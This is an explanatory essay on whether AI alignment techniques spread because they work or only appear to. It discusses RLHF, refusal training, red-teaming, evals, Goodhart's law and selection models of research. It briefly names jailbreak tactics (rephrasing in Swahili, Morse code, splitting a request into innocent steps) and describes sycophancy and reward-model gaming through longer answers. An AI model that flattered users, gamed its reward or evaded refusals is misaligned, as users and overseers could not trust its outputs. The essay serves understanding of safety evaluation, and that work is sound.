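# Are alignment techniques adopted because they work or because they look as if they work?

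## What does it mean to adopt a technique because it looks effective?

An alignment technique is a method meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave as its developers or users intend, or to check that it does. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can choose among dozens of these techniques, but only a handful have become standard across the industry. A recurring criticism is that developers adopt techniques that seem to improve safety, and that whether the techniques actually improve it has much less influence on which ones spread.

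The criticism depends on distinguishing a technique's apparent effect from its true effect. The apparent effect is how much the technique seems to improve safety by the signals adopters look at, such as test scores. The true effect is how much it reduces harmful or unintended behaviour in actual use. The two often match, but critics argue that they differ often enough to affect which techniques the field adopts.

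### Why the claim is hard to settle

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem". Most AI research has to show that a system can do something, while alignment research has to justify high confidence that a system will not do something, even under pressure. Until a rare failure occurs, a technique that would prevent it has the same record as one that would not.

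Aviation has had this problem for longer. Lofquist (2010), in *The art of measuring nothing*, followed the Norwegian air navigation provider Avinor through a large reorganisation. After warnings that safety margins had shrunk, Norway's accident investigators reviewed the whole industry in 2005 and found the level of safety high. They added that with so few accidents, the statistics could hardly show whether flying had become safer or more dangerous, and that any harm from such changes seldom shows up as accidents for several years. Pilots and air traffic controllers, meanwhile, believed that safety had declined noticeably. Nobody could determine from the accident record who was right. The organisational theorist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event" (quoted in a lecture on safety by Hollnagel, 2017). Reliability is invisible partly because people do not know how many mistakes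 they could have made and didn't.

The comparison with aviation is limited because airliners rarely crash, while chatbots fail in small ways every day and developers can count those failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, puts the number of users affected by AI safety incidents in the millions. The aviation problem does apply in full to rare and severe harms, such as a model giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and it is worse there because nobody has decades of accident data to start from.

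### Four practices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. For example, a chatbot writes two versions of a note to a neighbour about a barking dog, and a paid rater picks the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The chatbot then writes more answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes RLHF as the main way of fine-tuning AI models and human approval as a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour.

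Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful. A chatbot that politely declines to explain how to read a partner's private messages has probably had this training. In the simplest version, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to imitate the refusals. Many developers also train on disguised versions of the same requests.

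Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The red team may consist of employees, outside experts or other AI systems. If the chatbot declines the question about the partner's messages, a red-teamer might ask again in Swahili, put the question in Morse code, or break it into steps that each look innocent. Researchers have used all these methods to get forbidden answers from models. The strength of red-teaming is that testers can adapt to the particular system they are testing.

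A safety evaluation, or eval, tests whether a model has a dangerous ability or tends to behave harmfully. Like a driving test, it sets every candidate much the same tasks and applies the same pass mark. For example, a developer might ask a model a few hundred questions about handling dangerous pathogens and compare its score with a threshold fixed beforehand. Casper and Mindermann say that evaluations of what models can do are almost ubiquitous but vary greatly in rigour. They also point out that risk assessments, which draw on these tests, determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

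RLHF and refusal training change a model, so in principle one can measure their true effect by comparing how the model behaves in use with and without the training. Red-teaming and evals leave the model unchanged and reduce harm only through what people do next, such as repairing a fault or holding back a release. A test can therefore fail by missing a fault or by finding one without changing anyone's decision. A clean result is also ambiguous in a way that a training result is not, since a red team may find nothing because the model is safe or because the team had too little time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against reading such a result as proof of low risk.

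### Who selects, and by what signals

A selection process is any process in which things vary, some are copied more than others, and copies resemble their originals. Darwin described living things in these terms, but the logic doesn't require genes. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) applies it to research methods and supports the argument with a formal model. Laboratories work in different ways, the habits that lead to publication also lead to jobs, and students pick up habits from their supervisors. The paper draws an analogy with giraffes, whose necks lengthened because long-necked giraffes got more food and left more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched.

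Alignment techniques roughly fit the description of a selection process. Developers try different methods, and the successful ones spread through papers, shared code and staff who change employers, with the main recipe largely unchanged. Unlike in biological evolution, a company can test a technique before copying it, and where the tests are good, selection favours techniques that work. We therefore can't tell what is being selected for just from knowing that selection occurs, because that depends on who is choosing and what they can see.

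Four groups do most of the choosing among alignment techniques. Peer reviewers help decide which techniques become known, based mainly on what a paper contains. Product teams decide what goes into a chatbot, within budgets and release dates. Funders choose among proposals before there are results. Regulators can require a practice, as existing rules already do with risk assessment. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and how well different safeguards work. None of these groups can directly observe a technique's effect on rare, severe harms, so they rely on signals, four of which matter most here.

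The most familiar way for a technique to look effective is to win on a benchmark, a standard test on which methods compete for a score. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) credit shared benchmarks, whose results are hard to argue with, with incredible progress in machine learning. But they also show that a win can depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. They ranked more than 55 models on every possible selection of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first. SuperGLUE does not measure safety, so for alignment this result is only a warning that a winner may owe its place to the choice of tasks. An early win can also lead to higher scores later, because a method that gains recognition attracts follow-up work and tuning. Dehghani and colleagues accept this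 as a valid way for a field to advance, but they ask what the same effort would have achieved if researchers had spent it on something else.

Researchers call the money, effort or lost performance that a safety technique requires its safety tax. A low tax is a real merit, because a technique protects nobody if its tax is so high that nobody uses it. But sometimes what makes a technique burdensome is also what makes it effective. Some verification tools, for example, could give evaluators firmer assurance that a model has a particular safety property, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current methods can rarely compete on performance. A product team that rejects such a tool may be making a sensible trade-off or may just be choosing the method with the lowest safety tax, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

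Publishability is how readily a technique yields papers that journals and conferences accept. Publication forces researchers to describe a method clearly enough for others to copy and criticise. But positive results are easier to publish than negative ones, and a paper can pass review without anyone having repeated the work. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person is thin evidence, and the study's margin of error means the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Still, the result suggests that alignment papers tend to discuss their own limitations without citing independent tests of their main claims.

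Demonstration appeal is how well a technique comes across in a short display to non-specialists, such as a company's board or a minister. A demonstration is some evidence that a technique works, and funders have reason to be wary of a technique that nobody can show them. But a refusal on stage shows only that the model refused that wording on that occasion, whereas a single successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one crowd-sourced project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

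### Deceit, error and selection

People who say that the industry prefers the look of safety may mean any of three things. They may mean that companies deceive others by promoting techniques they know do little. They may mean that developers honestly overestimate what they have built. Or they may mean that techniques that look effective get copied while others are forgotten, whatever anyone intends.

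These claims need different evidence. Showing deceit requires proof of what people knew, usually from internal documents or witnesses, and showing error requires proof of what they believed. Selection can be argued from the record of adoption alone, by comparing what spread with what was known about its effects. Better information should correct an honest error, but it does little about selection, since people who act on it may lose out to those who don't. Smaldino and McElreath make the same distinction for science in general, between researchers who knowingly exploit the incentives and researchers who do their best while the system rewards weak methods. They suspect that both happen, but concede that there isn't enough evidence to say in what proportion.

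The word "safetywashing" tends to blur these distinctions. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with alignment researchers. He modeled it on greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product seem better for the environment than it is. The post opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron reportedly spends little on upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that feature the preserve, though a footnote cautions that the source for this might be misleading. The post's example from AI is a newly launched company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world, and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl also mentions hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. He guesses that these signs do a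 little good and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care, so the word covered more than deliberate deception from the start. He may not have been the first to use it, since a commenter remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018. A later study of safety benchmarks used the word in its title and tied it to gains in general ability. In a sense broad enough to cover all these uses, safetywashing is presenting something as progress in safety when it is not, whatever the motive.

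### Three conditions

Evidence about motives is scarce, so the more useful question is what the record of a technique's adoption would have to contain. A technique fits the claim if it meets three conditions:

1. The signal can rise without the true effect.
2. Adopters relied on that signal.
3. Either adoption survived evidence that the effect was missing, or adopters passed over a more effective rival.

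A technique's flaws don't by themselves show that developers adopted it because it looks effective. Every technique has flaws, and a list of failures usually bears only on the first condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with a chatbot that warmly praises a user's haiku even though it has the wrong number of syllables. If raters enjoy flattery, ratings can go up while answers get no better. But that doesn't show whether developers took high ratings as proof of safety, or whether they had anything better to use. The same report calls RLHF an effective way to teach models beneficial behaviour. It also recommends layering several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. By that reasoning, a developer can be right to keep a technique even when they know exactly how it fails.

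Most of the difficulty lies in the third condition. The people who kept the technique must have had access to the contrary evidence, and that evidence must show that the effect was absent, not just partial. A rival technique must have been usable at the time. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which is good evidence that effective techniques go unused. But a company can neglect an effective technique because it costs too much or because nobody required it. The neglect supports the claim only where the company instead used something that looked better.

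## Can honest researchers end up spreading weak methods?

Honest researchers can spread weak methods if careless work produces more publishable results than careful work and newcomers learn their methods from the people who publish most. Careless methods then spread even though nobody cheats or decides to cut corners. Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model of this argument because, they reasoned, an explanation that fails in theory can't be right in practice. Their model is about science in general, and whether it applies to AI safety depends on some of the model's details.

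### A hundred honest laboratories

The model contains 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, each of which is either true or false. A share b of new hypotheses are true. Smaldino and McElreath set b at 0.1 and suspect that it is much lower in many real fields. Each laboratory has a power, W, which is the probability that it gets a positive result when a hypothesis is true. It also has an effort, e, which runs from 1 to 100 and represents everything it does to keep false hypotheses from passing the test, such as collecting more and better data.

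Power without effort is easy to achieve. A laboratory that declares every hypothesis true will never miss a true one, but it will also accept every false one. In the model, the false-positive rate α, which is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, therefore depends on both traits:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More power raises α and more effort lowers it. But effort takes time, so careful laboratories start fewer studies. In each round of the simulation, a laboratory begins a new study with probability

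h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

Journals in the basic model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The chance that a study leads to a publication is therefore the chance of a positive result:

bW + (1 − b)α

The first term covers true findings and the second covers false ones. The table applies the three formulas to one laboratory over 100 rounds, with b = 0.1 and W = 0.8.

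| Effort (e) | False-positive rate (α) | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 80 | 6.4 | 19.2 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

At an effort of 75, the laboratory wrongly accepts only 5% of false hypotheses. Yet its false discovery rate, the share of its positive findings that are false, is 36%, because false hypotheses outnumber true ones by nine to one. If the laboratory cuts its effort to 10, the false discovery rate rises to 75%, and it publishes about 3.3 times as much. Because it works faster, it also publishes slightly more true findings, so someone who looked only at those would think well of it. Most of the increase in output comes from getting positive results more often, which multiplies output by 2.56, while starting more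 studies multiplies it by 1.28.

At the end of each round, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its parent's traits, occasionally with a small random change. Some laboratories end up putting in slightly less effort through these random changes, not because they choose to be careless. They publish slightly more, and so found more laboratories that inherit their lower effort.

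Smaldino and McElreath started every simulated laboratory at an effort of 75 and ran the simulation 50 times, for a million rounds each. With power fixed at 0.8, effort fell to its minimum. When they fixed effort and let power change, power and the false-positive rate both climbed to 1, so every study "confirmed" its hypothesis. They call this case unrealistic because no real laboratory could get away with confirming every hypothesis.

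Since at least 1962, statisticians have complained that studies of human behaviour are too small to detect the effects being studied. Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in actual research, using 44 reviews covering 1960 to 2011. They found that the typical study had about a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no improvement over the period. Selection would explain why decades of complaints changed so little, but so would researchers consciously chasing publications.

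### Why replication was not enough

Scientists are supposed to catch false findings by repeating one another's studies. Smaldino and McElreath added replication to the model on terms that strongly favoured it. Journals published every replication, whatever its result, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned for that finding. In one set of runs, every laboratory had to devote a fixed share of its studies to replication. Effort fell more slowly, but it collapsed even when half of all studies were replications.

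The reason is that new laboratories copy the top performer in a group, not the average one. Smaldino and McElreath showed this with a simpler population in which half the laboratories had an effort of 75, half had an effort of 15, and none copied another. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but a few careless ones by luck never had a false finding exposed, and these had the highest scores. Replication would prevent this only if laboratories repeated every published study several times, which Smaldino and McElreath consider implausible.

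Another reason, judging by the formulas, is that the laboratories that replicate studies belong to the same population, so their standards fall too. At minimum effort, a laboratory that repeats a study of a false hypothesis will wrongly confirm it two times out of three.

For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023), Kohrt rebuilt the model from its written description before looking at the original code. The main results held, including those with a fixed share of replications. But the rebuilt version exposed a coding error in a different run, where laboratories were meant to evolve their own replication rates but the program ignored those rates. In the corrected run, replication rose until it made up nearly all studies, after about 730,000 rounds, and then declined. Effort still fell, because careless replications spread and journals published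 them whatever they found. This makes the corrected run more discouraging than the original for anyone who hopes that more checking will fix a field. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) issued a correction, and their conclusion stands.

The collapse is not inevitable, however. In the original model, laboratories pick hypotheses blindly, so effort doesn't improve the ideas they test. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let effort improve the choice of hypotheses as well, for instance through theory or wider reading. In their main example, a laboratory with minimum effort picks true hypotheses 1% of the time, and a very careful one approaches 25%. A careful laboratory that starts to cut corners now loses output, because it picks more false hypotheses and its tests are still strict enough to reject most of them. High effort can therefore be stable, and the population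 moves towards it from many starting points.

Even in this version, a field that starts out careless can stay that way. The model protects a field because careless laboratories run out of good ideas. When Stewart and Plotkin instead gave every laboratory hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true, regardless of effort, standards collapsed as before.

### Choosing by a noisy signal

In the laboratory model, success depends on the number of publications, which nobody designed to measure quality. People who adopt alignment techniques, however, often look at signals that are meant to measure a technique's true effect, such as benchmark scores. In the simplest case, the signal is noisy but unbiased.

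Suppose that a technique's signal equals its true effect plus random noise. Suppose also that the two are independent, centre on zero and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Write σv² for the variance of the true effects, a measure of how widely they spread, and σn² for the variance of the noise. Then:

expected true effect = signal × σv² / (σv² + σn²)

If true effects and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A technique that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average, and the rest is luck. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the true effects, its variance is nine times as large and the fraction drops to one tenth, so the expected advantage of the same technique is 0.4 points.

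Adopters who take scores at face value will therefore be disappointed, most of all by the top-scoring techniques. But because the fraction is always positive, a higher score still means a higher expected effect, and the top scorer is still the best choice. Noise alone exaggerates how well the winners work, but it doesn't favour weak techniques.

The result changes when some techniques have noisier tests than others. Suppose half of all techniques go through careful tests, with noise as large as the true effects, and half go through sloppy tests with three times that noise. A carefully tested technique with a score of 3 has an expected effect of 1.5. A sloppily tested one with a score of 6 ranks higher, but its expected effect is only 0.6. Nearly all the highest scores will belong to sloppily tested techniques because their scores vary more. An adopter can correct for this by discounting each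 score according to its noise, but that requires finding out how each team ran its tests, which takes far longer than comparing the scores.

The harm noise does also depends on its distribution. Under the normal distribution, very large errors almost never happen. Under heavy-tailed distributions, they are still rare but much less so. Leaked test questions could produce heavy-tailed noise, with most models scoring about what they deserve and a few that trained on the answers scoring far higher than they should. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that normal noise does little harm even under strict selection, because the link between signal and goal among the top scorers weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With heavy-tailed noise, the link can vanish or even reverse. They estimate that in such cases a signal with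 a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, which most researchers would consider high, can't safely pick out anything narrower than about the top half of candidates. Picking the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

Thomas and Kwa (2023) reached a similar result in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true effects, selecting for ever higher scores eventually does no better than picking at random. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a related paradox in a simple model of selection by performance, where the average skill of the survivors can rise and then fall.

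One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that they treat the error as independent of the true effect. The reader argued that in practice a signal tends to fail in particular circumstances, such as when a proposal is clever enough to manipulate the expert judging it. This seems right, so the statistics of noise can't settle whether selection favours weak techniques. That depends on what besides a real effect can raise the signal.

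### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four different problems that people now use the phrase to describe.

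They call the mildest variant regressional. Anyone who selects for a high signal also selects for luck, as in the formula above, and this happens with every imperfect measure. Under that formula's conditions it leads only to disappointment, but the other variants can lead adopters to prefer a weaker technique.

In the extremal variant, the signal tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, which makes it a poor guide to storm damage. Something similar can happen with a safety test that contains only harmful requests. A chatbot that declines more of them is probably safer up to a point, but one that declines everything gets a perfect score even though nobody would want to use it.

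The causal variant arises when people raise the signal in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Pupils who understand a subject do well in exams, but a teacher can also raise marks by drilling exam technique. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical case from RLHF. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give high scores for length. Training against that reward model then makes answers longer without making them better.

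In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, that the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. A developer does much the same when it tunes its model to the one benchmark a regulator looks at. The other three variants don't require anyone whose aims differ from the adopter's, so they can happen to a single honest team that trusts its own measurements.

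Even when people can raise a signal without the effect, selection doesn't automatically favour weak techniques, because it also matters how much that costs. Suppose a team has twelve weeks. A week of real work adds one point to the technique's true effect and one point to its score. A week of polishing, such as tuning the technique to the benchmark, adds three points to the score and nothing to the effect. A team that spends r weeks on real work gets a score of

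r + 3(12 − r) = 36 − 2r

Each week spent on real work instead of polishing lowers the final score by two points, so an adopter who picks the highest score picks the team that did the least real work. If a week of polishing adds only half a point, the score becomes 6 + r/2, where r is the number of weeks of real work, and the same adopter picks the best technique. Polishing can raise the benchmark score in both cases, but the score misleads the adopter only in the first, where a week of polishing adds more points than a week of real work.

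In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careful laboratories work more slowly and get fewer positive results. Safety testing can put careful developers at a more direct disadvantage. A developer that looks hard for faults in its model will have a longer list of known faults than a competitor that barely looked. If buyers or journalists compare the lists, the developer's thorough testing will count against it.

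### Does the model fit AI safety?

The laboratory model can be applied to alignment research by treating each hypothesis as a claim that some technique reduces harmful behaviour. Low effort then means weak testing, where the inventors run their technique on a standard benchmark and perhaps against a few known attacks, but nobody studies how it works and then tries to break it. A positive result is a paper reporting that the technique helps, and other teams copy the methods of whoever publishes such papers most often.

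In this translation, b is the share of proposed techniques that really work. Nobody knows what it is, but the lower it is, the stronger the incentive to test weakly. A team that cuts its effort from 75 to 10 publishes 3.3 times as much if a tenth of proposals work, but only 1.6 times as much if half do. When half work, the same cut raises the false share of the team's findings from 6% to 25%.

In Navaie's pilot study, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent test of its main claim. This is consistent with low effort, but it is much weaker evidence for selection. The model predicts that standards fall over time as careless teams multiply, and a single sample of papers can't show a trend. A young field may also test its claims weakly just because good tests don't exist yet.

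The model's outcome also depends on its publication rule. Smaldino and McElreath believe their result is robust as long as either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort increases output. By the model's formulas, if journals published every result, the team that cut its effort to 10 would publish just 1.28 times as much as the careful team, because speed would be its only advantage. If careful work also took no longer than careless work, that advantage would disappear.

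Safety research falls somewhere in between. A team that finds its own technique useless has little to publish, but a team that breaks someone else's technique has a positive result, and researchers can build careers on such attacks. The original model includes no such critics. Smaldino and McElreath also accept that hiring people for the quality of their work as well as the quantity may be enough to keep a field's standards high. *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022) reviews later models, including one from 2019 in which publishing more negative results, improving peer review and allocating funding partly at random together hold back the decline.

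In Stewart and Plotkin's version, the outcome also depends on where better techniques come from. If teams that study why AI models misbehave also find better techniques, the benefit makes up for the extra effort of careful work, and alignment research could settle at a high standard. If techniques come mostly from trial and error, the original model fits better.

The model leaves out companies, which also do some of the selecting. A company that builds a technique into a product spends computing and staff time on it, and bears some of the losses when it fails. That gives the company a reason to test the technique before adopting it, which should filter out many techniques that only appear to work.

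But companies can also help weak methods spread, through what Wu and colleagues call industrial selection. A company funds scientists whose methods happen to produce results it likes. The scientists are sincere and don't change their views, but the funding helps them publish more and train more students than their colleagues, so their methods spread. This happened in research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. AI companies employ many alignment researchers and could shape the field in the same way, but the heart drug case isn't evidence that they do.

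The biggest difference is probably that users and attackers test alignment techniques without needing a grant or a journal's approval. Once a technique is part of a popular chatbot, millions of people try it on requests its inventors never thought of, and some of them are determined to break it. Smaldino and McElreath thought it implausible that anyone would repeat every study several times, but a widely used safeguard goes through far more trials than that every day. If refusal training failed on plainly worded requests, users would find out within hours, however well it had done in the paper. The laboratory model is therefore probably too pessimistic about common and visible failures.

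Users test a technique only after a company has adopted it, though, so the many techniques that exist only in papers get none of this free testing. Users also rarely report failures that they don't notice or that they enjoy, such as flattery. When a chatbot with several safeguards gives a dangerous answer, the public tends to blame the company, and outsiders often can't tell which safeguard failed or who invented it. In the model, by contrast, a laboratory is punished when its false claim fails to replicate, and even that doesn't stop standards from falling.

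The most serious gap concerns safeguards against rare, severe harms. Ordinary use rarely tests them, and the few people who would test them deliberately have no reason to report what they find. The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from tests that developers and researchers design themselves, which is much closer to the situation of the 100 laboratories.

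## Why did RLHF become the standard way to train assistants?

RLHF became standard mainly because it made language models much more useful at a small fraction of the cost of building them. Developers and customers could see that benefit for themselves. In the longer term, the researchers who developed it wanted to prepare the way for methods that could control far more capable systems. Early evidence on whether RLHF also made models less harmful was mixed.

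### The procedure

A language model fresh from its initial training has only learned to continue text, so it may not treat a request as a request. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They used four steps:

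1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by the model. Ranking nine answers settles 36 pairwise comparisons at once.
3. The reward model learned from these comparisons how to score answers.
4. The reward model then guided further training on about 31,000 prompts that nobody had labelled.

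The reward model rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than the alternative is expected to be chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher is expected to be chosen 88% of the time. Chess ratings predict game results in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

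In the last step, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average, over all the prompts:

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r is the reward model's score. The probability that the model gives this answer is π(y|x) now and was π₀(y|x) before the last step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its strength. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is about 0.46 points. The reward model was trained only on answers similar to the original model's, so its scores are less reliable for very different answers. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

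Developers usually carried out this step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a model in small steps.

### From backflips to chatbots

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first wrote about this approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on costly human judgements. Their concern was reasonable, because reinforcement learning could take thousands of hours of trial and error, and nobody could afford to have people rate all of it.

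The reward model solved this problem because people only had to judge a small sample of the system's behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors took three to five seconds to choose the better clip. Between 30 minutes and five hours of their time was enough for most tasks, and they gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it was unclear how anyone could have written a formula that rewards a good backflip.

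Christiano had considered using a program that knew the true score, instead of human raters, to make the choices. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. This is unusually direct evidence that the wish for a persuasive demonstration shaped a project. But using human raters was also a harder and more informative test, because people make mistakes and such a program doesn't. The paper reported results for both, and on some tasks the system did better with human feedback than with the true score.

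Christiano didn't think RLHF would be enough. He expected simple versions to run into trouble once AI systems did things whose consequences people couldn't judge. He was more interested in harder methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people evaluate difficult work. These methods also learn from expensive human judgements, so he wanted to get basic RLHF working first. He also thought that if nobody had built RLHF, few people would listen to warnings about how it might fail.

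The later steps took longer than Christiano had planned. An early attempt to use RLHF on language models in 2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and a follow-up on summarising text made the method seem ready for products. Colleagues then applied it to the company's commercial models, which led to InstructGPT in early 2022 and ChatGPT at the end of that year. Christiano had hoped for a prototype of amplification by the end of 2018. He later concluded that he had underestimated, by a factor of about 100, how large models would have to be before debate and similar methods gave interesting results. RLHF was therefore ready for products well before the methods it was supposed to lead to, which may be enough to explain why it spread and they didn't.

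### Low cost and high ratings

RLHF took little computation compared with training the model it improved. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days to train the largest InstructGPT, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. A petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine completes in a day at a quadrillion operations per second. They also saved labour by relying on a single contractor's judgment for most comparisons, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

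At first, RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step, though InstructGPT still lagged on some of the tests. They made this change because they expected lost performance to affect which techniques developers adopted: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

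InstructGPT's most impressive results came from human ratings. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompts included examples to help it follow instructions. A separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

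RLHF did not show the same advantage on the benchmarks researchers already used. Ouyang and colleagues argued that those benchmarks were a poor guide to what customers wanted. Only about 18% of customers' requests involved answering questions or sorting text into categories, the tasks easiest to score automatically, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. To test this, they trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of benchmark tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

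The argument is convincing, and the test prompts came from customers whose requests weren't used in training. Still, the training aimed to produce answers that raters preferred, and raters' preferences were also the main measure of its success. Such a test can't detect mistakes that raters miss.

### How much did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT?

ChatGPT probably did more than any paper to make RLHF the industry's standard training method. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Christiano published his post that month, and commenters argued about how much of this success was due to RLHF.

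Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano disagreed and thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar impact. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was a chat assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

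Neither Christiano nor Habryka had a clean comparison of models trained with and without RLHF. Christiano pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF, and said that head-to-head tests he had seen showed a real but modest improvement from RLHF. But the two models may have differed in other ways. Habryka later pointed to the erratic chatbot that Microsoft launched in Bing in February 2023, which outsiders guessed had been trained without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because it repeated itself more than older models without RLHF.

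The InstructGPT experiments better isolate what RLHF contributed. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only on the first step, imitating the contractors' demonstrations. Raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. This supports Habryka's view that RLHF added a lot to imitation, at least with the data and models of 2022. It does little to explain why ChatGPT became popular, since a better model inside a tool for programmers might have attracted far fewer people.

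If Christiano is right, competitors may have copied RLHF because it was part of a successful product, even though most of the product's success came from other things. This resembles what biologists call genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it sits next to a useful one.

### Cheaper successors

If cost drives adoption, cheaper versions of RLHF should spread even when they work slightly less well. One cheaper version is AI feedback, which replaces human raters with a language model that compares answers using written criteria. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes the reward model.

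AI feedback was cheaper than human feedback and generally better overall, with no clear advantage or disadvantage on safety. For *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on 14 different sets of preference data and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. The model's average score rose from 56.8 before this training to 58.1 with the best set of human judgements and 61.0 with the best set of AI judgements. Its safety score rose from 91.8 to 93.1 with the best human-labelled set and with one AI-labelled set, but only to 91.9 with the AI-labelled set that had the highest overall average.

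The same experiment showed that human preferences can make a model less safe. Two of the datasets consisted of votes by volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Training on one lowered the safety score to 67.3, and training on the other lowered it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

DPO relies on a mathematical shortcut that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) published in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For any reward r, an exact formula describes the model that maximises the RLHF objective:

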